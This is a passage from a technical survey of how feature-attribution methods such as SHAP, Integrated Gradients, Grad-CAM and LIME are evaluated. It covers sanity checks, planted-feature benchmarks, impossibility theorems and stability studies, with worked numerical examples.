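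They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should rely on features that an untrained one would not favor. In one, each picture held a digit and sometimes an added shape, and they trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they placed two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps clearly differed from those for an untrained network. The evidence is example maps rather than averages, but it shows that the method can respond to what a network has learned.

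This is consistent with Nie and colleagues' findings, because they kept the network fixed and changed the class to be explained, whereas Yona and Greenfeld changed the training task, which also changes the early layers. Guided backpropagation may show what those layers have learned to detect and still be useless for explaining why the network chose "espresso" over "acorn".

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the similarity measure. The part of SSIM that matters here compares two patches A and B through their variances σ² and their covariance σ_AB:

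(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8, the value is about 0.8. If the method outputs fresh random noise each time, the covariance is 0 and the value is almost 0. Low similarity counts as a good result in this test, so noise gets close to the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they did so well.

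They also object that randomising the later layers changes less than expected. If the early layers filter out the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so an accurate attribution gives it a low score both before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were strongly correlated, so an accurate explanation should also have stayed largely the same.

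Binder and colleagues started from two tests that disagreed. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly when the weights were randomised, but clearly beat gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients when the test replaced high-scoring patches with blurred ones. Several of these researchers helped to invent LRP, and removal tests have faults of their own, so the disagreement does not show that LRP is right. Still, they are right to recommend using randomisation to check whether the weights affect the attribution at all, and not to rank methods by how much the attribution changes.

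A pass therefore shows only that the attribution depends on the weights; the map can still be wrong. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that a failure does not establish that a method is generally insensitive to the weights. That is fair for failures on photographs of single objects, but too lenient for the positive-only versions of LRP, whose failure has a proven cause and whose maps barely change even when the class being explained changes from "Persian cat" to "King Charles spaniel".

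### Planting a feature the classifier must use

Randomisation tests can show that an attribution ignores the classifier, but not that it picks out the right features. To test that, experimenters need to know which features the classifier relies on. Adding a watermark to every photograph of one bird species does not ensure that the classifier relies on the watermark, because it might still recognise the bird.

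Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solve this by spoiling the labels. They keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the planted feature according to the new label. A classifier that ignores the planted feature can't be expected to get more than max(r, 1 − r) of the images right. With r = 0.5 the bird is no help at all, and any classifier that does much better than chance must be using the watermark. The score is the share of all attribution that falls on the region F where the planted feature can appear:

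Attr%(F) = Σ_{i in F} |φ_i| / Σ_i |φ_i|

F has to include every place where a planted feature could appear. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a classifier can identify the second class from the absence of a watermark at the top. An attribution that highlights the empty strip is then correct.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to separate pairs of similar bird species, with r = 0.5 and one of five planted changes: a watermark, blur, noise, or a shift in brightness or hue. They kept the 70% of networks that were more than 95% accurate on new images. The planted region should have received nearly all of the attribution, but none of the five methods (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, giving the planted region 69% of the attribution on average where it covered 40% of the image, compared with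 40% for random scores.

The methods also missed the cases that matter most for finding faults. They often found a watermark when it was present, but not when the network based its decision on the watermark's absence. They were no better at finding less visible changes than obvious ones, and SHAP was worse at finding less visible watermarks. As networks became more accurate during training, and so relied more on the planted feature, Attr% rose steadily only for SHAP on watermarks.

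When r is above 0.5, the original image also helps predict the label. With r = 0.7, the bird alone allows at most 70% accuracy and the planted feature allows 100%, so Shapley values computed on accuracy would give the planted feature at least 80% of the credit. In 120 further runs with r between 0.5 and 1, the share of credit SHAP gave the planted feature fell as expected as r rose, but only for watermarks.

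The results for text were worse. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A recurrent network with an attention layer was over 97% accurate, which was only possible by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Models with a built-in step that selects words before classifying them did much better, but when half of each review had articles unrelated to the label, one version selected some of those too.

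A low Attr% does not always mean that the attribution is wrong. For example, a hypothetical linear classifier for 10,000-pixel images might give a weight of 1 to each of the 400 pixels in a watermark and a weight of 0.05 or −0.05 to each of the other 9,600. A watermark that brightens its pixels by 1 moves the output by 400. If the other pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, together they move it by about 5, so the classifier hardly ever makes a mistake. The gradient map gives the weights exactly, yet its Attr% is 400/880, or 45%. The many small scores correctly describe the classifier's sensitivity to those pixels, but they explain almost none of its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues test whether an attribution shows why the classifier is accurate, which is what someone hunting for artefacts wants to know.

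### Grids of photographs

In the grid pointing game, the tester joins photographs of different classes into a grid and asks for an attribution for one of the classes. The score for the photograph in cell i is the share of positive attribution that lands there:

L_i = Σ_{p in cell i} max(φ_p, 0) / Σ_p max(φ_p, 0)

In a 2 × 2 grid, perfect localisation scores 1 and attribution spread evenly across the cells scores 0.25. To make the test fair, testers use only photographs that the classifier recognises with high confidence. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) uses a threshold of at least 99%.

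The classifier can still use cells other than the correct one. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two different breeds of dog in opposite corners. The second dog shares low-level features with the first and affects the first breed's logit. Occlusion correctly highlighted both dogs, but this lowered its score in the game.

Rao and colleagues' remedy, DiFull, changes the network instead of the pictures. Each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately and gets its own final classification step, so the other cells cannot influence its logit, and any attribution to those cells is false. They also put the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class. A milder variant, DiPart, separates only the final step and leaves some overlap at the borders between cells.

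Grad-CAM highlighted a butterfly in a corner that had no connection to the logit. A small example reproduces the error. Suppose a 2×2 feature map detects butterflies and has values of 5 in the top left and bottom right and 0 elsewhere. Only the top left is connected to the logit, with a derivative of 1. Grad-CAM averages the derivative over the four positions, which gives 0.25, and multiplies the whole map by it. Both butterflies then score 1.25, so L is 0.5 instead of 1. HiResCAM multiplies each value by the derivative at the same position, so it would give the disconnected butterfly 0.

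Rao and colleagues argue that the usual comparisons are also unfair, because gradient methods have the harder task of explaining the whole network, while Grad-CAM normally explains only the part after the last convolutional layer. When they applied the methods at the same layer, some of the apparent differences essentially vanished. A longer study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), found the same trends in deeper networks such as ResNet-152. LRP could beat every other method there, but only with carefully chosen rules, and the best choice depended on the architecture. Smoothing the maps also raised the scores of some methods considerably, as blurring did in removal tests.

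DiFull establishes only where attribution must not go. A map that fills the correct cell with one flat colour gets a perfect score without showing which part of the photograph mattered. The original game has the further problem of rewarding localisation even when the classifier uses information from elsewhere.

### Drawing the whole image

Experimenters have more control if they generate the images themselves. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) drew cartoon birds in 50 classes, using five kinds of part (beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail). The classifier is free to use any of the parts, so they measure its reliance on each one by redrawing the bird without it and recording how far the logit falls. They then correlate these falls with the attribution each part received. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not take the image off-distribution.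 They applied this and related tests to 24 combinations of network and explanation method, and found strengths and weaknesses in all kinds. The correlation treats the effect of removing one part as the right answer, so a method that measures contribution can score lower when two parts are interchangeable.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) tests attribution methods on small images containing Tetris shapes. Only the shapes determine the label, and in the harder tasks neither shape predicts it alone. One measure of correctness is the proportion of the highest-scoring pixels that lie on the shapes. Popular attribution methods often did no better than random scores or edge detectors, and the same method could give very different maps for different networks trained on the same task. However, some attributions counted as errors may be accurate, because a classifier can need background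 pixels that are unrelated to the label.

### Can attributions reveal a fault?

Finding a planted feature in a benchmark is easier than finding an unknown fault in a real classifier. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) gave classifiers several kinds of fault and checked whether attributions exposed them. Attributions could expose reliance on a spurious background, but they did not reliably identify mislabelled training examples. Methods with a modified backward pass also could not distinguish a trained network from one whose later layers were random.

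The study also tested whether people could use the attributions to identify defective classifiers. Participants played quality testers at a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs with the classifier's predictions and attribution maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. They failed to identify the defective classifiers from the attributions and relied mainly on whether the predicted labels were right. Checking the labels is sensible when they are wrong, but it doesn't help detect a classifier that gives correct labels for bad reasons.

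Zhou and colleagues dispute the part about backgrounds. The images showed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, and the attribution was expected to lie entirely on the background. But a network they trained on the same data was highly accurate on backgrounds alone, on animals alone, and on both together, so an attribution that highlighted the animal might have been correct. A classifier that can use a planted feature may also use other features, which is the reason for spoiling the labels.

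In both that study and most planted tests, the experimenter knows where to look. A follow-up by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asks what happens when the user has no such suspicion. The researchers trained pairs of classifiers, one on normal data and one on data where an artefact such as a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background indicated the class. They then made three comparisons:

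- They compared the faulty classifier's attributions on images with the artefact against the known location of the artefact. This is the situation of a user who already suspects the fault and has the right images to check.
- They compared the two classifiers' attributions on ordinary images. A user who suspects nothing may have only these, and if the attributions look alike, there is no warning.
- They compared the two classifiers' attributions on images with the artefact. If the attributions look alike here, the normal classifier will raise a false alarm.

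The attribution methods were ineffective when the user did not know the artefact in advance, especially for artefacts such as blur that do not stand out in a map. They also suggested that the normal classifier relied on artefacts it did not use. The study also tested explanations based on human concepts and on influential training examples, with broadly the same results.

This is a serious problem for the most common argument in favour of attribution. The newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting" was easy to see because the word was plainly irrelevant. A heat map over a slightly blurred background looks like any other heat map over a background, so it doesn't show that blur is the cause. To learn that, the user has to think of blur and test images with and without it, and that test gives the answer without the heat map.

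### Intervening inside a language model

The same approach works on features inside a network, where an experimenter can change a feature directly and watch the output. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They extracted 32,768 features from the model's seventh layer with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the model's internal state as a list of features, most of them zero at any moment. They trained two classifiers on these features to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, one linear (76% accurate) and one a small neural network (74%). They then computed SHAP scores for each classifier.

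They then increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how the next-word logit of "wonderful" changed relative to that of "awful". The table gives the rank correlation between these effects and the average scores across 116 frequently active features. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Scores | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
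| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| SHAP, small network | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, small network | 0.28* | −0.05 |

For the small network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input correlated much more strongly with each other (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so here too agreement between methods did not guarantee fidelity.

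The modest correlations are weaker evidence against SHAP than they appear, because SHAP explained the added classifier while the effects came from GPT-2's choice of next word. The SHAP scores are exact for the linear classifier, so any mismatch must come from the difference between the classifier and GPT-2, or from how the study summarised the scores.

Averaging the scores across sentences explains much of the result for direction. For a linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its average values in the test and baseline sentences. Both sets came from the same collection, so that difference is mostly sampling error. A feature with a weight of 2 that averages 0.30 in the test sentences and 0.32 in the baseline sentences scores −0.04, even though it counts in favour of "positive". Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem, but they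 did little better. Among the features active in a sentence, the correlation between score and direction of effect was 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the small network.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits with a known effect. They either added a clause expressing a sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, then checked whether the linear classifier's SHAP scores identified the internal features that had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions. The deletions did affect GPT-2, whose preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of the pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads changes over many features, each too small to stand out. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar problem in photographs, where the methods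 often located a watermark but missed the reason for a decision that depended on its absence.

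## What has been proved about the limits of attribution?

Planted-feature tests show that existing methods fail on particular classifiers, but leave open whether a better method would succeed. Mathematical proofs can answer that question for whole families of methods at once. The broadest of these proofs concerns the common practice of using attributions to predict how changing a feature will affect the output.

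### One feature, wrong sign

Problems can arise even with a single feature. Suppose the output is f(x) = x² − x, the input is x = 1, and the baseline is +0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. The output is 0 at the input, −0.16 at +0.8 and 1.44 at −0.8, so the baseline average is 0.64. With only one feature, completeness requires its score to be 0 − 0.64 = −0.64. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give this score.

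The slope at x = 1 is 2x − 1 = +1, and raising x to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11, but a user would probably conclude from the score that raising x lowers the output. The score correctly measures x's contribution, since the output is 0.64 below the baseline average, but it doesn't measure the slope.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider functions of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They show that for baselines like the one above, the score and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of these functions. With n = 2 and the ±0.8 baseline, the signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time.

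People draw conclusions about a feature's effect from its attribution score. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival result.

### No better than guessing

Their main theorem treats the user's question as a hypothesis test. Say a loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the classifier's output. The applicant sees only the attribution φ and applies some rule to it, which answers "lower" with probability h(φ) and "raise" otherwise. Two numbers describe how good the rule is:

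Specificity = the smallest value of 1 − h(φ) among models whose output rises

Sensitivity = the smallest value of h(φ) among models whose output falls

(This is sensitivity in the sense used for medical tests, not the derivative.) The theorem states that for any complete and linear attribution method, and any rule,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always answering "raise" scores 1 + 0 = 1, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The same holds for other pairs of behaviours near the input. For example, a user has to tell "flat" from "changing" to find out whether a classifier relies on a watermark.

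"Linear" has a narrow meaning here: if the classifier is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary in both directions from its current value, and the baseline sometimes lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. A black image usually does.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in either of the two ways near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

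The proof exploits the freedom to bend a function far from the input. Bending it there changes the baseline average, and completeness then forces the score to change too, although nothing has changed nearby. Here are three functions that all output 0 at x = 1, with the same ±0.8 baseline:

| Function | Slope at x = 1 | Output at 0.8 | Output at −0.8 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x² − x | +1 | −0.16 | 1.44 | −0.64 |
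| x² − x near 1, bent further away | +1 | −0.16 | −1.84 | +1 |
| 1 − x near 1, bent further away | −1 | 0.20 | 1.08 | −0.64 |

The first two functions are identical near the input but get scores of opposite sign. The first and third get the same score, but the first rises and the third falls. If a rule answers "lower" with probability q when the score is −0.64, it is right about the first function with probability 1 − q and about the third with probability q, and these add up to 1. For more features, Bilodeau and colleagues add up one-feature functions of this kind, and linearity lets them adjust each score separately.

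Integrated Gradients and Shapley values satisfy both of the theorem's axioms, but the inference from their scores to the classifier's behaviour fails. Sarpong and Commey are therefore not quite right to summarise the theorem as saying that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem is more of a problem for Deng and colleagues, who regard the axioms behind Shapley values as strong theoretical support for their fidelity. Those axioms make the scores add up to the right total, but a total measured from a distant baseline may contain no information about the effect of small changes to the input.

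### Does it happen with trained networks?

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets: five tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three sets of small images. For 20 test inputs per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether attributions could predict the results on two tasks:

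- **Recourse:** does increasing the feature give a higher output, on average, than decreasing it? A score above some threshold counted as "yes".
- **Spurious features:** does changing the feature make the output vary unusually much? A large score of either sign counted as "yes".

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks but no better than chance on others. This version of LIME added small random noise instead of deleting features, so all three methods used only the model's behavior near the input. On images, every method was near chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular networks had learned simpler functions, for which slopes are more informative.

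The recourse result is partly due to the test's rule for interpreting scores. If a linear classifier gives a feature a weight of 2, and the feature's value is −1 and its baseline is 0, the score is −2. Under the test's rule, this is evidence that increasing the feature won't help, although it will. Dividing the score by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline (value minus baseline) would recover the weight. If the baseline is instead the feature's minimum, the difference is never negative and this error disappears for linear classifiers. That may be one reason Integrated Gradients generally did better with a minimum baseline than with a baseline of zero, which was the average value in the rescaled tables. Still, people read scores this way, and the theorem covers every possible rule, including ones that correct for the difference.

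I would put less weight on the image results.

These results concern single pixels, but someone reading a heat map wants to know about regions. The SHAP scores for images also came from hiding groups of pixels.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the worst case among all models in a rich class. It shows that the scores alone cannot rule out a misleading attribution, but not that the attribution for any given classifier is misleading. A user who knows that the classifier is linear can work out its behaviour exactly.

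Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes to the input, the gradient reliably distinguishes features that matter from features that don't. Complete and linear methods can fail even then, because their scores depend on a distant baseline. For example, small changes to the inputs of min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) do not affect the output, and the gradient is correctly 0, but Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.5.

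Gradients can also be uninformative about larger changes to the input. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider all the functions that would give the observed prediction. They call an explanation informative if learning it narrows these to a less complex set, where complexity is roughly how well the functions in the set can fit random labels. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the classifier could be any differentiable function, but informative if its slopes and curvature are known to be small. Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. This standard is demanding, since the slope at a single point can be enough to answer a narrow question even if it rules out very little about the rest of the function.

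A user with a well-defined question can also skip the attribution and query the classifier directly. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to know whether it moves by ε or more anywhere within a distance δ. If it does, the output must differ from its starting value for a distance of ε/L on either side of the peak. A random query therefore detects the movement with a probability of about 2ε/(Lδ), or half that if the peak is at the edge of the range. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the probability is 0.4, and five queries detect the movement 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90% with no false alarms takes roughly 20,000 queries for ten pixels of a watermark.

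### Completeness or local dependence

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, an earlier paper, shows the same tension without a hypothesis test. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its input space divides into regions, each with fixed weights and a constant. The paper calls an attribution weakly dependent on the input if it stays the same throughout a region, as gradients do. This property is the weak form of the sensitivity claim, and the paper proves that it is incompatible with completeness.

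Its example is a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives:

| Input | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

All three inputs lie in the region where x₁ has three times the weight of x₂, yet the ranking of x₁ and x₂ reverses between the first input and the last. Most of the path to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the other region, where x₂ has the larger weight. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem strengthens this result: a complete and linear method cannot even approximately satisfy weak dependence, because its scores would then carry some information about the local weights.

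The paper's way out is to score the network's constants as well as its inputs:

f(x) = Σ_i x_i ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_k b_k ∂f/∂b_k

where the b_k are the constants. These scores satisfy both properties. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the first constant gets the whole output at (1, 1) and everything else gets 0. This is exact, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to know which words made a review positive.

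### Credit for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, judge Shapley values by a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. Huang and Marques-Silva found classifiers for which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value.

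Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example with two features, each 0 or 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

At the input (1, 1), fixing x₁ guarantees an output of 1, so x₂ is irrelevant. But when Shapley values are averaged over all four rows as equally likely baselines, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 0.25. With (0, 0) as the baseline, x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 1, and with (0, 1), x₁ gets −0.5 and x₂ gets 0. The other two baselines give both features 0, so the positive and negative values for x₁ cancel. The cancer-trial inference would fail here, since x₁ scores zero but is the only feature that can change the output by itself. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case because it applies only to features with more than a few possible values.

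*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions of any number of variables, not just in tiny tables. Létoffé and colleagues describe continuous functions where this also happens. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva show that relevance also has a practical meaning, since the smallest set of changes that alters a prediction never includes an irrelevant feature.

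In the replies that Létoffé and colleagues quote or cite, nobody disputes the arithmetic. One reply cites SHAP's record of discoveries and its more than 34,000 citations, and others suggest that domain experts check the results. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity cannot establish rigour and that expert checks of complex models are error-prone. A stronger defence is that Shapley values divide the gap between the output and its average (1 − 0.75 in the example) and were never meant to identify what guarantees the output. Sufficiency also has a weakness as a standard for photographs, because the guarantee has to hold even for combinations of pixels that no camera would produce.

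Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the choice of v(S), the value given to a set of features, rather than Shapley's formula itself. One replacement sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise. In the example, this gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) instead computes scores directly from the minimal sufficient sets, without Shapley values.

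The tool nuSHAP estimates the corrected scores. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1 that focuses on the top five features. Average overlap ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies iris flowers to 0.00 for a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits. They describe these results as essentially no correlation, which is accurate for the digit network but not for the iris tree. For complex classifiers, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so a set of pixels that passes may still fail on an input outside the sample.

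## How stable are attributions?

The proofs in the previous section concern one fixed classifier and one fixed input. In practice, the same object can be photographed in slightly different ways, and developers retrain their classifiers. Attribution scores can change for three reasons:

- The input changes slightly, for example because a photograph is noisier.
- Developers retrain the classifier with the same architecture but different random numbers.
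- Someone reruns a sampling method such as LIME or KernelSHAP, which draws new random masks or baselines.

A change in the scores is certain to be an estimation error only on a rerun. In the other two cases, the classifier's behaviour may have changed too, and if so, a faithful attribution should change with it.

### Small changes to the input

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed that adding a constant to the input data can change many methods' attributions even when it has no effect on the model. For example, if a classifier computes 2x₁ + x₂, gradient × input gives the two features scores of 2 and 3 at (1, 3). Adding 2 to both features and subtracting 6 from the output to compensate leaves every decision the same, but the scores at the shifted point (3, 5) are 6 and 5, so the ranking reverses.

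The gradients stay at 2 and 1. Integrated Gradients gives the same reversal as gradient × input if the baseline stays at zero, but not if the baseline moves with the data, from (0, 0) to (2, 2). Kindermans and colleagues conclude that attributions should respond to a transformation of the input in the same way the model does. For methods with a baseline, the example mostly shows that zero means something different after the shift.

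Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) looked for worse cases. They found that changes too small to see can drastically alter an attribution map while the predicted class stays the same, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, recount. A common measure of this kind of instability is the largest value, over small changes δ, of

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

The ratio of the change in attribution to the change in input can be high even when the attribution is correct. For f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), moving from (0.6, 0.39) to (0.6, 0.41) raises the output only from 0.99 to 1, but both partial derivatives drop from 1 to 0. The ratio is about 71 for the gradient, although the gradient is exactly right at both points, and about 0.85 for Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. An attribution map that is the same for every input has a ratio of 0, the best possible, even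 if it reveals nothing about the classifier.

### The FASS benchmark

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's benchmark, FASS, compares the attributions for an original image and an altered version only if the classifier predicts the same class for both. They applied it to Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP (a sampling relative of Integrated Gradients), Grad-CAM and LIME, on four networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the transformer ViT-B/16). They used about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The alterations were a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, brightening, added noise and JPEG compression.

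The score averages three kinds of agreement between the maps:

FASS = (S + R + J)/3

S is SSIM, the measure of visual similarity. R is the rank correlation ρ rescaled as (ρ + 1)/2. J is the overlap between the 100 highest values in each map. Unrelated rankings still get an R of 0.5, so a FASS score of 0.4 means less agreement than it seems to.

Without the filter, up to 99% of the compared pairs would have had different predicted classes. That figure comes from the shifts, brightening and compression. The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* reports that fewer than 0.1% of ImageNet pairs (fewer than 40 of 40,000) passed the filter under each of these changes. This contradicts the main paper, which reports that every condition kept at least 553 pairs. Filtering would be justified even if the 99% figure were wrong, because rotation and noise also changed the prediction for 27%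 to 64% of ImageNet images, depending on the network.

Rotation and noise are therefore the conditions to rely on. These are the ImageNet scores from the supplement, averaged over the four networks:

| Method | Rotation | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Grad-CAM was the most stable method and LIME the least stable under both changes, for every network and dataset. Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP were nearly tied, except under noise on ImageNet and COCO. The ImageNet results deserve the most weight because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar did not fine-tune the networks for the other two datasets.

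Grad-CAM's lead does not show that it is more accurate. Its maps for the convolutional networks start as a 7 × 7 grid, with each cell covering 32 pixels of the image's width, so small disturbances tend to average out. The rotation test also compares the maps without rotating one back to match the other. A point 80 pixels from the centre moves about 21 pixels, so a method that correctly follows a dog's ear to its new position gets a lower score. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar state that a method can be perfectly stable and still highlight irrelevant features. They also acknowledge that the filter does not account for confidence. If noise lowers the probability of "Labrador" from 0.95 to 0.40 but "Labrador" remains the top class, the pair stays in the test, even though a faithful attribution might well change.

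### Running the same method again

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP five times on the same classifier and input. Each run filled in absent features from a new sample of 100 data rows. In one example from a German credit dataset, the first run attributed a loan refusal mainly to the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. Another run attributed it mainly to savings, the checking account and credit history.

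That example is not typical of the dataset. For a transformer designed for tables, the leading feature kept its place in 96–97% of runs on the German credit data and on a diabetes dataset. On Give Me Some Credit, a much larger dataset, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. The scores changed little. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many features had similar scores, so a small error was enough to reorder them. This reordering was almost undetectable with a measure based only on the size of the changes. Rankings could be unstable even when the prediction had high confidence.

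Larger samples can reduce this kind of instability because they give more precise estimates, but they require more computation. Replacing the random rows with a fixed summary of the data, made by grouping similar rows, takes less computation. This made the scores much steadier, but on Give Me Some Credit it also moved them away from the scores computed with all the training data. For a decision tree, the top three features differed substantially from that reference in 89% of comparisons using the summary, versus 6% using random rows. The summary is a different baseline, so the scores measure something slightly different. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the ranking varies.

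### Equally accurate classifiers

More computation does not make attributions more stable if the classifiers themselves differ. Suppose two columns of a table are always equal, and three training runs produce the classifiers 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂. All three give the same output for every row, so accuracy tests on such data cannot distinguish them. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the contributions are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), each correct for its own classifier. Real columns are rarely identical, but training can divide weight between strongly correlated columns almost as arbitrarily.

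Researchers call a collection of nearly equally accurate models a Rashomon set. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) examined which random choices in training make attributions differ between such models. They trained pools of 100 networks on three tabular and two image datasets. Within a pool, they varied the starting weights, the order of the training examples, the random switching-off of units during training (dropout), or all three. They then compared the top-scoring features of networks with similar accuracy, using only inputs for which both networks predicted the same class.

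Different starting weights generally produced the lowest overlap on the tabular data, while the choice of random factor made less difference on the images. Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy, but those networks disagreed more in their predictions. Apicella and colleagues caution that low overlap is evidence that networks rely on different features but does not prove that their internal mechanisms differ.

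Explanations can also depend on the kind of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out that a tree-based model and a linear model can classify someone identically but imply different ways to change the result. Summaries of attributions over many images may be more stable than maps of single images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found that correlations between models' attributions, computed over image regions, remained stable across training runs for ResNet50 and InceptionV3.

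### A theorem about correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that some of this instability is unavoidable. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerned what scores can reveal about one fixed model, whereas this one concerns a single ranking meant to hold for many models. It uses three definitions:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher score in that model.
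- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it orders every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.)

The theorem assumes that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one model scores j higher and another scores k higher. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say j. A stable ranking then also puts j first for the model that scores k higher, but a faithful ranking for that model must put k first. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer.

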